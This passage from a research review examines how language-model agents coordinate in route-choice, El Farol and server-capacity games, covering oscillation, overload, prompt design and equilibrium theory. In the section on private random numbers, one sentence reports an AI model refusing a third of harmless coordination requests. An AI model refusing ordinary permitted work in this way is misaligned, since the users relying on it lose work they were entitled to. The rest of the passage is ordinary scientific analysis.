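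The overall average of 71 minutes was well below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but nearly all of the remaining delay fell on the agents. If the agents represented real customers, those customers would be worse off than people who chose for themselves. They might notice and stop using the agents, or the developer might fix the problem. The experiment allowed for neither, because the agents' model and prompt stayed the same throughout.

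Imbalance was higher with 15 agents than with five in all eight comparisons (p = 0.004). The p-value is valid only if the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful because some groups shared recruitment sessions. The researchers also filled the groups that needed more people before the others, so participants in different kinds of group may have differed in other ways. Still, every group with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every group with fewer.

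### Limits of the experiment

Every prompt asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which could have encouraged the second-guessing that kept them off the empty road. The people's instructions did not include this request, so the instructions may explain part of the difference between people and agents. However, agents also switch more than people in a different task. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups repeatedly submitted numbers that determined a group total. Language models changed their numbers more often than people at every group size, and their switching declined little over the game.

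Because each decision was a separate call to the model, the agents could not remember why they had made earlier choices or note that a strategy had failed. Five groups of 20 agents that saw all their past trips still froze under the warning, so more history alone did not help. An agent that could write down a conclusion such as "the other road is always empty" might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

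The two roads were identical. Multiplicative weights update never becomes chaotic on identical roads, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether language-model agents can. The less crowded of two identical roads is also the faster one. On unequal roads, a tip about crowding could send agents to the slower road, and most of the population might be right to stay on the busier one.

All the runs also used the same travel-time formula. Changing it would help show whether the agents follow something like a learning rule. If a full road took 40 minutes instead of 100, the logit learners would become stable even with reports, because the factor 1 − 5w would become 1 − 2w. Agents that sent a constant 96% of the population to the emptier road would keep swinging just as widely, although they would lose less time with each swing.

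## Why other route-choice experiments with language models settle

Several earlier studies report that language-model commuters approach equilibrium, whereas in the two-road broadcast experiment they swung between roads or crowded onto one. Most of these studies come from transportation researchers who wanted agents that behave like people, so they gave them memories, personalities and a reluctance to change routes. Some populations of agents stopped switching routes altogether. In others, the load kept swinging from day to day and only its average was close to equilibrium.

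### Agents that stay put when the roads are equal

Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, had 40 agents choose between two roads for 20 days. The first road took 20 + 3f minutes and the second took 40 + f, where f is the number of agents on that road. On day 1 the agents had no experience, and all 40 took the first road because it is faster when empty. The trip took them 140 minutes, while a single agent on the second road would have needed 41.

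Some of the 40 agents then switched roads and others stayed. If all of them had switched, they would have overshot as far as possible. After six days of adjustment, the split was 15:25, where both roads take 65 minutes, and no agent switched again.

Each agent drew on its own past trips. The researchers also told the agents to reason step by step, to consider that others were adjusting too, and to show the inertia of human travelers. They attribute the gradual start to this inertia. They do not name the language model they used.

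Inertia can also explain why the agents stopped. If agents change roads only when the other road was at least 10 minutes faster, they will stay put at any split from 13:27 to 17:23, because each agent who moves changes the difference between these roads by 4 minutes. The GPT-5.4 mini agents in the broadcast experiment had no such tolerance, and with the tip alone most of them kept changing roads even near balance.

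The evidence is limited because Liu and colleagues report a single 20-day run and did not repeat it without the inertia instruction. They did remove that instruction in a companion experiment, in which 40 agents chose when to leave for work through a bottleneck. The agents overreacted to delays and converged more slowly or not at all. Without the reminder that others were adjusting, they left earlier and earlier. The prompts in the broadcast experiment contained a similar reminder, so such a reminder is not enough to make a population settle.

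### Close on average, unstable from day to day

*AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent called LLMTraveler and tested it on the same five pairs of roads that Qi and colleagues had used with people. Groups of 16 agents chose between the two roads each day for 100 days, with three runs for each pair. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

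Each agent had a randomly generated personality and background. Its prompt contained yesterday's travel times on both roads, the number of times it had taken each road, and a smoothed average travel time for each, in which the latest observation had a weight of 20%. The prompt also encouraged agents to consider routes they had explored less.

Average travel times were mostly within 10% of equilibrium, but the daily loads varied more than with people. The table shows the results for two identical roads. At equilibrium, the split is 8:8 and every trip takes 22 units. The loads, average trips and slopes follow from the travel times and switching curves that Wang and colleagues published. As before, swings grow if the slope is below −1.

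| Travelers | Mean load on first road | Standard deviation | Average trip | Slope at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.0 | 1.8 | 22.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.0 | 2.6 | 24.0 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8 | 2.3 | 23.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5 | 3.1 | 24.5 | −0.4 |
| Yi-medium | 10.4 | 2.5 | 24.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.1 | 6.6 | 32.9 | −1.1 |
| Independent coin flips | 8.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | |

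GPT-4o had the most even average load of the five models and by far the largest swings. If all 16 agents had switched routes together every day, the standard deviation of the load would have been 8. GPT-4o's slope is just past the stability limit, and its fitted curves imply a load that alternates between about 3 and 13 agents. The slopes are rough because the curves relate switching only to the previous day's travel times, but they still distinguish the model that cycled from the four that fluctuated.

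Wang and colleagues observed that GPT-4o agents with different personality profiles tended to choose the same road. Agents may therefore still make the same choices even if a designer writes a different character into each prompt.

The agents' choices were more stable on a larger network with four origin-destination pairs and five routes for each pair. There were 85 agents, each representing 20 travelers. The share of agents that changed routes rose at first and then fell. By day 100 it was below 20% for every model except Yi-medium, and close to zero for GPT-4o, the model whose choices had swung most on two roads.

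One possible reason is that agents on the larger network learned from their own trips and developed different habits. Two GPT-3.5 agents with the same origin and destination came to prefer different routes, although their average times for each route differed by less than 1.5 minutes. Another possible reason is that crowding mattered less on the larger network. One agent added 0.4 minutes to each road segment it used, on trips of about 71 minutes, while on the identical roads one agent added 2 units to a trip of about 22. The study does not separate these two explanations.

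### One agent for a whole population

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) used a single agent to represent all travelers with the same origin and destination. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and maintained a probability for each route, and the travelers split across the routes in exactly those proportions. Each day the agent received the travel times on all its routes, and its prompt included all earlier dialogue. The simulations lasted 50 days on three standard test networks, the largest with 528 origin-destination pairs.

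This design removes all differences between travelers, so it is a direct test of what an identical population does. Sun and Li measured the distance from equilibrium as the share of total travel time that travelers would save if they could all take the fastest route at current travel times. They compared three ways of updating the probabilities:

- The model wrote the new probabilities itself. Play was still swinging strongly after 50 days.
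- The model first named the routes it wanted to use more, then wrote the new probabilities. Play kept swinging on two networks, but on the largest the gap fell to about 2% and stayed there.
- The model only named the routes, and a fixed formula moved a fraction 1/(3 + t) of the other routes' probability to them on day t. Play came close to equilibrium within about ten days on every network.

The last result is mostly due to the formula. Sun and Li also ran a version without a language model, always shifting travelers towards the previous day's fastest route by the same shrinking steps, and it settled about as quickly. With two roads, the load can never overshoot by more than one step, and the steps shrink from a third of the travelers on the slower road to about 2% of them by day 50.

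Sun and Li's formula works much faster than the shrinking learning rate discussed earlier. Under multiplicative weights update, a large delay can move many users at once even when the learning rate is small. The formula limits that movement directly, whatever the delay or population size. But travelers who have become this slow to move would also take a long time to respond to a closed road.

The model's own judgments may have contributed a little to the settling. It sometimes named a second route that was nearly as fast as the best one, and sometimes named none because the difference was negligible. But when it had to choose the size of the change, it did not choose smaller changes as the days went by, even though the dialogue showed how long the simulation had been running.

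### Eight descriptions of the same history

A language model has to read the history of the game as text, and the same history can be written in many ways. Goodyear and colleagues tested eight ways of writing it, using the two networks that Rapoport and colleagues had used with people. Groups of 18 agents played 40 rounds on each network. The agents ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these results also describe an older model.

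The eight descriptions combine three choices:

- An agent saw either its own past routes or also how many agents had taken each route.
- It saw either its payoff in each round or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route.
- It received either the full chat, including its own earlier replies, or a compact summary of all past rounds.

The summary made the largest difference on the network with two equal routes. The less crowded route carried about 40% of the agents when they had summaries and about 15% when they had the full chat. If each of 18 agents chose by coin flip, the less crowded route would carry about 41% on average, so the agents with summaries split about as evenly as they would by chance. Their regret was also four to five times lower than with the full chat.

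| What the agent saw | Variation in load on two routes, full chat | Same, summary | Agents on the extra route, full chat | Same, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes, payoff | 7.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own routes, payoff | 7.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's routes, regret | 6.7 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own routes, regret | 8.0 | 2.1 | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The first two columns of numbers are measured in agents. Goodyear and colleagues label them standard errors, but they are far too large for that and must be standard deviations across rounds. On that reading, the average trip on the two equal routes cost between 350 and 371 with the full chat and between 306 and 314 with a summary, compared with 300 at equilibrium.

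The last two columns are for the network with the extra link, where all 18 agents take the new route at equilibrium. Showing agents their regret helped here too, as did giving them less detail about others. With the full chat, agents that saw their own routes and regret did almost as well as agents with a summary. Regret is especially useful on this network because the new route is never worse than the others, so an agent on it always sees a regret of zero. On two equal routes, the same information did not steady agents that had the full chat.

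Showing agents only their own routes generally reduced switching on both networks. This fits the theory, in which shared information synchronizes the users who react to it. However, regret partly reveals the conditions on the other route, so these agents still had some information about the crowd.

Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with the full chat reacted mainly to the latest round, while a summary helped agents use the whole history. They base this on an informal reading of the agents' reasoning. In one case, an agent with the full chat predicted that many drivers would move to a route and then chose that route itself. If they are right, the theory would explain the difference, because a smaller weight on the latest day raises the stability limit.

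But a compact history is not enough to make agents settle. The agents in the broadcast experiment also saw a short list of their own trips, and without a traffic report they alternated almost completely. However, their list covered only five days, they used a different model, and they had to answer with a one-sentence reason, whereas Goodyear's agents reasoned step by step. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

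### When the same description has opposite effects

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* shows why advice about prompts may not carry over from one model to another. In its experiment, 17 agents had positions on a circle, and each could move forward, stay or move back. This was not a congestion game, because the agents had no goal, memory or costs, and gathering in one place was neither good nor bad for them.

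In each of 100 steps, every agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself. The description was either a summary in six numbers or a histogram that divided the circle into 24 sections, labeled by their midpoints or by their boundaries. The researchers also varied how far each chosen move carried an agent.

GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered in all 12 runs with the summary and in none of the 24 with a histogram. With the larger moves, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gathered in all 12 runs with a histogram and in none of the six with the summary. With the smaller moves, they gathered in none of six runs with the summary, two of six with midpoint labels and five of six with boundary labels.

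The summary contained less information than the histograms, but that may not fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 mini also responded differently when the researchers changed only the presentation of the same six numbers. Putting them in a table shifted about 15% of the choice probability to other actions, and adding irrelevant text shifted about 41%. Repeating the same prompts gave a difference of about 7%. The researchers measured these shifts on fixed positions, so it is unknown whether presentation alone can determine if a population gathers.

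For route choice, then, Goodyear's result with GPT-4o is a reason to test summaries on other models, but weak evidence of how those models will behave.

### A proof that reasoning agents reach equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that AI agents can reach equilibrium without special training. The paper's theorem applies to games that repeat forever. If agents learn to predict how the others will play, and eventually respond almost optimally to those predictions, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

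Each agent can pick one hypothesis about the others at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and respond optimally to it, rather than weighing all its hypotheses at once. This lowers the agent's payoff while several hypotheses remain plausible, but the loss disappears as the evidence rules out the wrong ones.

In the broadcast experiment, an agent that flipped a coin every morning would have been on the nearly empty road about half the time, and its trips would have averaged around 60 minutes instead of 95. Neither lasting alternation nor persistent concentration can therefore be an equilibrium, even in the repeated game, so the theorem would rule out both if it applied to this experiment.

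The proof makes three main assumptions. Agents see what every other agent did in each round. Their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which means that they never rule out anything the others actually do. In the version closest to a language model, the agent chooses from a finite list of possible strategies that includes the one the others are using.

The remaining assumption restricts the game. At least one player must be able to commit to an action and, when the others respond in their own interest, do at least as well as that player could guarantee if the others tried to do as much harm as possible. The ten-user game meets this condition. If one driver commits to road A, four others join and five take road B, so the driver's cost is 5. If the other nine wanted to harm the driver, they could each choose a road by flipping a coin, which would make the driver's expected cost 5.5 on either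 road.

Identical agents are a bigger problem for applying the theorem than the game itself. Two copies of a model that receive identical prompts and choose between two roads without randomness will always choose the same road. A copy that correctly predicted its counterpart's choice and responded well would take the other road, so the copies cannot do both, however carefully they reason. At least one of the theorem's conditions must therefore fail.

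Randomness can separate two identical copies, because once they happen to take different roads, their histories differ and both can stay where they are. It helps less in a large population, where individual randomness averages out. If every copy has a 96% chance of taking road A, almost all of them take it. Identical copies can be at equilibrium on two equal roads only if each chooses almost evenly between them. This may be difficult for language models. Sun and Li cite two studies in which models playing rock-paper-scissors favored some moves over others.

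The agents that stayed on the crowded road in the broadcast experiment also failed to learn as the theorem requires. They often expected others to switch, although hardly anyone did. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agents saw only five days of their own trips and never saw others' individual choices. The theorem also puts no limit on how long learning takes, so even agents that meet every assumption could play badly for a long time first.

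Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma but no congestion games, and reports that the results agree with the theory. In the main method, the model chose a label for its opponent's strategy from a prepared list, and a program simulated possible responses and selected the best. This needs no extra training, but a designer has to be able to list the relevant strategies. On a shared road, the list would have to cover a whole population of agents learning in the same way.

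One of the five games, about sales promotions, suggests a practical way around the problem of identical copies. The two players can do well by taking turns, one promoting in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. They can take turns because each knows which player it is. Numbered commuter agents could use a similar convention, such as odd numbers taking one road and even numbers the other, but they would then be following a shared plan instead of learning their way to equilibrium.

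### What the settled populations have in common

The starting state does not explain which populations settle. Liu's agents all began on one road and reached equilibrium, while the agents in the broadcast experiment began near an even split and moved away from it. A long memory is also not enough to make agents settle. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 agents both kept swinging even with the entire dialogue in the prompt.

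The populations that came closest to equilibrium reacted less to the latest round. Liu's agents had instructions to be reluctant to change, Sun and Li's formula limited each day's change, and Goodyear's summaries apparently drew the agents' attention to earlier rounds. In the first two cases, the researchers built in the restraint, and an agent that simply tries to find its user the fastest route may not have it.

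| Study | Memory | Feedback | Starting state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two roads | Own past trips, with instructed inertia | Travel times from experience | All 40 agents on one road | Stopped at equilibrium after six days |
| Wang and colleagues, two roads | Smoothed average for each road | Yesterday's times on both roads | No experience | Near equilibrium on average; GPT-4o cycled |
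| Wang and colleagues, larger network | Smoothed average for each route | Own trips | No experience | Switching fell, to almost zero with GPT-4o |
| Sun and Li, model sets the probabilities | Full dialogue | Times on all routes | Probabilities chosen by the model | Mostly kept swinging |
| Sun and Li, formula with shrinking steps | Full dialogue | Times on all routes | Probabilities chosen by the model | Near equilibrium in about ten days |
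| Goodyear and colleagues, two routes, full chat | All rounds and own replies | Payoff or regret | No experience | Large swings |
| Goodyear and colleagues, two routes, summary | Compact record of all rounds | Payoff or regret | No experience | About as balanced as coin flips |
| Broadcast experiment, no report | Own last five trips | Own travel time | Random, near an even split | Nearly all agents alternated together |

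## Experiments with language-model agents competing for fixed capacity

In the two-road experiments, crowding delayed commuters, but they all arrived. By contrast, a server that can handle six jobs per round rejects the seventh. In several games with this kind of fixed capacity, language-model agents often overload the resource, meaning that they make more requests than it can serve.

Overload can come from three patterns. In an oscillation, demand swings between too high and too low. In steady overload, demand stays above capacity round after round. In one-round crowding, agents decide at the same time and pick the same option before they get any feedback. Only oscillation is the instability that day-to-day adjustment theory describes, and slower reactions would not fix the other two patterns.

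### The El Farol problem and the minority game

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide separately each Thursday whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The bar is pleasant if no more than 60 people come. Everyone knows the attendance in past weeks, forecasts this week's, and goes if the forecast is below 60.

A forecast that everyone shares makes itself wrong. If all 100 people expect a crowd of 30 at the bar, they all go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does. The result can be oscillation or steady overload, depending on the forecasting rule they share. If everyone expects the same attendance as last week, the bar alternates between full and empty. If everyone expects 100 minus last week's attendance, then after a full week they expect an empty bar, so they all return and it stays full every week.

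In Arthur's model, each person has a different set of forecasting rules and uses the one that has recently been most accurate. If 70% of the forecasts are above 60 for a while, only about 30 people come. Forecasts near 30 then prove more accurate than the high ones, so people switch to the rules that produced them, and more people go. Attendance ends up averaging about 60, although it keeps fluctuating and people keep changing rules.

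Attendance can average near capacity and still often exceed it. If each person independently went with a probability of 0.6, more than 60 people would come on about 46% of evenings.

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) turned the problem into the minority game. An odd number of players choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. A strategy prescribes a side for every possible record of which side won the last M rounds. Each player has a few strategies and uses the one that would have done best so far.

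The group's performance depends on how much the players' strategies overlap. With a memory of M rounds, about 2^(M+1) strategies differ substantially from one another. *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?* reports that players do better than they would by choosing at random when this number is close to the total number of strategies they hold. For 101 players with two strategies each, that means a memory of six or seven rounds. With a memory of two rounds, only eight strategies differ substantially, so the 202 strategies fall into sets of about 25 near-copies, and large groups of players change sides together. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* calls the range with too few different strategies "maladaptive", because nothing in the record then helps players predict the next winning side.

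Copies of one language model that read the same history could be an extreme case, because the whole population would share a single strategy. However, a model usually gives each option some probability instead of always choosing the same one, so its copies can spread out if the probabilities are not too one-sided.

### More overload than coin flips

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Dhwanil Mori and Neil Johnson tested language models from 2024 and 2025 in small versions of the El Farol game. They ran 43 games of 30 to 100 rounds, each with three or four agents. In each round, every agent decided whether to request a unit of a resource that had one or two units available. The agents knew the capacity and group size, and they saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. Many agents' prompts also gave them a personality, such as "optimist" or "contrarian".

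With four agents and two units, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had flipped a coin, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models find the same patterns in a short history and then make their requests together. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ and each agent requests with probability p, the variance of total demand is

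Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

When average demand equals capacity, a larger variance in demand generally means more overload. But demand can also exceed capacity because every agent requests too often. Four independent agents would reach the larger models' overload rate if each made a request in 74% of rounds, and the smaller models' rate if each did so in 64%. The overload rate barely depends on whether agents act together. At a request rate of 74%, it is 72.5% if the agents are independent and 74% if they always make the same choice.

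The paper's diversity score also suggests that the agents' choices were not correlated. For three agents, the score is 3 if their choices are uncorrelated and 1 if they always move together. Groups whose three agents had the same personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while a control group that flipped coins scored 2.80, so the language models' choices were no more correlated than chance would produce. One flaw is that the score treats an agent that never changes its choice as uncorrelated with the others. But the score would be close to 1 if all three agents switched together, so oscillation is unlikely even in the contrarian group, which the paper labels "oscillatory".

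The request rates are a better explanation. Nearly half of the 154 agents belonged to a cluster that made requests in 84.5% of rounds on average. Three agents made a request in every round and never received a unit. In the groups of three with one unit to share, overload ranged from 25% of rounds for cautious agents to 89% for optimists, whose prompt told them to expect that the bar would not be too crowded. The overload was steady, and the prompts caused at least part of it.

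The scoring also encourages requests. Agents gained a point for requesting when there was enough capacity or for holding back when there was an overload, and otherwise lost a point. With four agents and two units, an agent that requests gains a point if at most one of the other three does, while an agent that holds back gains one only if all three others request. These chances are equal when every agent requests with a probability of 0.65, which produces overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore close to the rate expected from self-interested players randomizing at equilibrium. Deciding by coin flip would produce less overload, but it is not an equilibrium because each agent could score higher by requesting more often.

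Steady overload can even be a fixed equilibrium here, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its choice alone. If three of the four agents always make requests, all three lose every round. If one of them held back instead, it would still lose, because the overload would end and an agent that holds back loses when there is no overload.

The comparison between larger and smaller models does not establish that more capable models cause more overload. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities, in group size and capacity, and in how randomness was added, and they give no confidence intervals. They also report two figures that cannot describe the same runs. They place 19 of the 20 larger-model agents from groups of four in a cluster whose members contributed to overload in 21% of rounds on average. But if three or four of the four agents caused an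 overload in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have contributed in at least 54% of rounds.

### The ratio of capacity to population

Johnson varied capacity in a separate experiment with seven agents, each built around a very small language model with 124 to 410 million parameters. The model read recent attendance as a string of digits and gave a probability for each possible next number. A program calculated f, the probability that demand would fit within capacity, and converted it into a request probability of

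pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Here p is the agent's disposition. At p = 1 the agent follows the model's forecast, and at p = 0 it does the opposite. In the more elaborate versions, dispositions changed with success, and in one of them agents with similar dispositions also formed "tribes".

In a simple benchmark, each agent made a request with a probability equal to capacity divided by population. The elaborate populations caused more overload than this benchmark when capacity was less than about half the population, and less overload when capacity was greater. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm.

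A simpler explanation is that average demand barely responded to capacity. The seven dispositions started evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If the models agree on f, the request probabilities then average exactly one half, whatever the forecast or capacity. Johnson reports that demand did stay around three or four agents. Seven agents who simply flip a fair coin would show the same crossover:

| Capacity | Overload, fair coin | Overload, probability matched to capacity |
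|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 32% |
| 3 | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 23% | 36% |
| 5 | 6% | 36% |

The coin flippers rarely exceed a capacity of five because they request only 3.5 units on average and leave the rest unused. The benchmark population tries to use all the capacity, so its demand often exceeds five.

With 15 agents, adding tribes reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and increased it by about 9 points when capacity was 67%. The results under scarcity are best described as steady overload. They provide little evidence about agents that read a prompt and choose for themselves, because an external program created the tribes and the language models did not reason about the game.

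Johnson also reports that some individuals do very well when the system does badly. With one unit for seven agents, overload occurred in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents in tribes that followed the forecasts won 84% of the time. Most of these wins must have come from holding back rather than from receiving the resource, because a request could succeed in at most 8.5% of rounds.

### Agents that talk to or watch one another

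In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 GPT-4o agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle and exchanged messages with others nearby. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside, and only those inside could tell. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

In all ten runs, attendance rose to the threshold and then tended to settle slightly above it. Agents responded to crowding in a sensible direction. Those inside the bar chose to stay inside 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Those outside chose to stay out 39% of the time when it was comfortable and 81.2% when it was crowded.

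This is a mild, steady overload. Agents could move only one square at a time, so they could not all enter or leave the bar at once, as players can in the repeated El Farol game. They also had no payoff to maximize, and in their messages they said they enjoyed the company even when the bar was crowded. The experiment therefore does not show that communication prevents oscillation.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let agents observe one another but not talk. Ten agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B played an El Farol game for 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. The researchers then varied the number of links that revealed what particular agents had done, from zero to all 90 possible links.

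The agents' total payoff tended to fall as the number of links increased, though not steadily. An agent's changes also depended on the past actions of the agents it observed, and in the game that rewards spreading out, it tended to avoid those actions. When many agents avoid the same crowded option, they can create a new crowd elsewhere. Ilami and Heydari suggest that this avoidance synchronized attendance, but a low total payoff could result either from swings in attendance or from attendance that stayed at a poor level.

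### Two servers and a traffic report

The clearest oscillation comes from the two-server experiment of Ezaki and colleagues, in which 16 GPT-6 Luna agents switched back and forth together when they saw a shared report of the previous round's requests. Server A had room for six jobs per round and server B for two, so every round left capacity unused:

| Round | Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Unused capacity |
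|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The last two agents finished in round 4. Full use of both servers would have completed all 16 jobs in two rounds. On average, a job waited 1.25 rounds after its first attempt when agents could see the request counts, and 0.83 when the researchers hid them. The best possible average was 0.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents also waited longer when they could see the counts, at 1.02 rounds compared with 0.90.

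Staying on the crowded server would have been better than switching. If all remaining agents had kept choosing A, they would have completed six, six and four jobs in three rounds, with an average wait of 0.88. On two identical roads, the delay is the same whether the crowd alternates between them or stays on one, but on servers of unequal size the delay depends on which server the crowd chooses.

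The swing stops when the jobs run out. It lasts longer if new jobs keep arriving, but the experiment did not include arrivals.

### When the report is out of date

In the main experiment, server A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered, and jobs expired after the fourth round. A status report showed each server's capacity from two rounds earlier, so it listed A as working during the outage and as down after the recovery. With perfect coordination, the agents could still have completed all 16 jobs.

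When Luna agents could see a compact version of the report and the request counts, they missed 61% of deadlines and almost never tried A after it recovered. The researchers then added 69 words to the prompt, explaining that A might start out unavailable, recover once and then stay available. They did not say when this would happen or tell the agents to try A. Missed deadlines fell to 7%. A similarly long reminder about the existing rules reduced them only to 52%.

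Most agents failed here because they relied on an old report and avoided a working server that had since become a good option. They were neither overshooting nor responding to the server's current crowding. Theories of stale reports usually describe a different error, in which crowds rush to an option that looked good a moment ago.

The request counts that caused the oscillation could also help agents meet deadlines. In one condition, Haiku agents missed 20% of deadlines with the counts visible and 74% with them hidden. If one agent tried A and succeeded, the others could see this from the counts before the status report showed it. An operator who hid the counts to prevent oscillation would also remove this information.

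Agents could also crowd A before any of them had succeeded there. To test this, the researchers had a program send all jobs to B for two rounds, then let 12 agents choose freely when A had just recovered. With the 69-word description and a more detailed report, 99% of Haiku agents chose A, and the Haiku population completed an average of 6.1 of eight possible jobs. Only 58% of Luna agents chose A, and the Luna population completed 7.5 because it kept using both servers.

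### Nine agents and room for eight jobs

In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave nine agents one final decision. A could process six jobs and B two. All nine saw a correct record that a request to A had just succeeded, although the status report still listed A as down.

With that record and the recovery description, every Haiku agent chose A in all 24 groups tested. Each group completed six jobs and left both places on B unused. An agent on A had a 6/9 chance of completing its job, but would have been certain to complete it if it alone had switched to B, so the split was not an equilibrium. The agents had no further round in which to respond, so the result shows crowding in one round but not whether they would have oscillated or stayed on A.

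The agents could not see one another's choices, so a perfect split would have required luck. A fairer benchmark is the best result for nine agents who choose independently, each taking A with the same probability p. If m agents choose A and the rest choose B, they complete

min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)

jobs. This equals eight only when m is six or seven. To find the best p, consider one agent and the other eight. Choosing A adds a completed job there if at most five of the others choose A, and choosing B adds one there if at least seven of them choose A. The best p makes these two events equally likely, which happens at about 0.74:

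| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed | Probability at p = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 6.7% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 21.2% |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 29.6% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 24.2% |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 12.7% |
| 4 or fewer | 5 or more | 6 or fewer | 5.6% |

Weighting the completed jobs by these probabilities gives an average of 7.40. If agents cared only about their own jobs and knew the numbers, they would choose A with a probability of 0.81 in equilibrium and complete an average of 7.29 jobs. This is only about 0.1 fewer than with the best independent choice. If they all chose A, they would complete 1.4 fewer than with that choice.

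In a later comparison, none of five current models reached the benchmark. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs on average because nearly all their agents chose server A. Sol and Opus fell short even with medium reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed an average of 4.88 jobs because about two thirds of its agents chose the smaller server.

More or fresher information did not reliably spread the agents out. Haiku agents all still chose server A when they learned that nine jobs were left, and the effect on Luna agents depended on the layout of the report. When the status report was only one round old and already showed the recovery, between 88% and 100% of Luna and Haiku agents chose A, even without the record of a success.

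Agents that share a prompt can crowd in this way even if their choices are otherwise independent. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often agents chose each option in a given condition, then calculated how many jobs they would complete if they chose independently at those rates. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, these predictions were off by an average of only 0.06 jobs. The agents crowded because their shared probability of choosing A was too close to 1.

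Random variation matters much less in a large population. With 900 agents, 600 places on A and 200 on B, agents who independently chose A with a probability of 0.72 would fill every place in more than 99.9% of rounds. If all 900 chose A, the 200 places on B would go unused. A large population of identical agents can therefore use the capacity very well if the model happens to split its choices in roughly the right proportion.

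Crowding does not always waste capacity. If only six jobs had been left, A could have processed them all. If the nine agents had had a second round, A could have finished the remaining three jobs then. In tests with Luna and Haiku, the loss disappeared in both cases.

### Private random numbers

Identical agents need something to distinguish them in order to choose different servers. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without explaining its purpose. They compared groups of nine agents in which no agent had a number, all had the same number, or each had a different number. The table shows the number of completed jobs in each condition, averaged over 24 groups.

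| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The researchers used the same 24 numbers in both number conditions and changed only how they distributed them. Sol agents sent 160 of 216 requests to A with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. With a shared number, however, agents in the same group mostly made the same choice. Seventeen groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B.

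Sol seems to have treated the number as a threshold. In a separate test, it never chose B in the 150 cases where the number was below 0.7, but it chose B in 44 of the 66 cases where the number was higher. Haiku and Luna received the same kind of number and hardly used it. Opus refused a third of the requests that included such a number, and its average fell to 5.71.

An explicit rule helped some models. When the prompt told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and let the others choose freely, Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33. Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of its free agents also chose B. When the rule covered every agent, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and averaged 7.46. They still fell short of 8 because the number of agents told to choose B varied from group to group.

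Random numbers therefore work best when ordinary software acts on them. A load balancer that assigns each job to a server would not depend on how a model interprets a number, and it could fill all eight places every time. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI could also assign the jobs and propose testing this approach against a simple scheduler with the same information.

### Bidding, taking turns and deadlock

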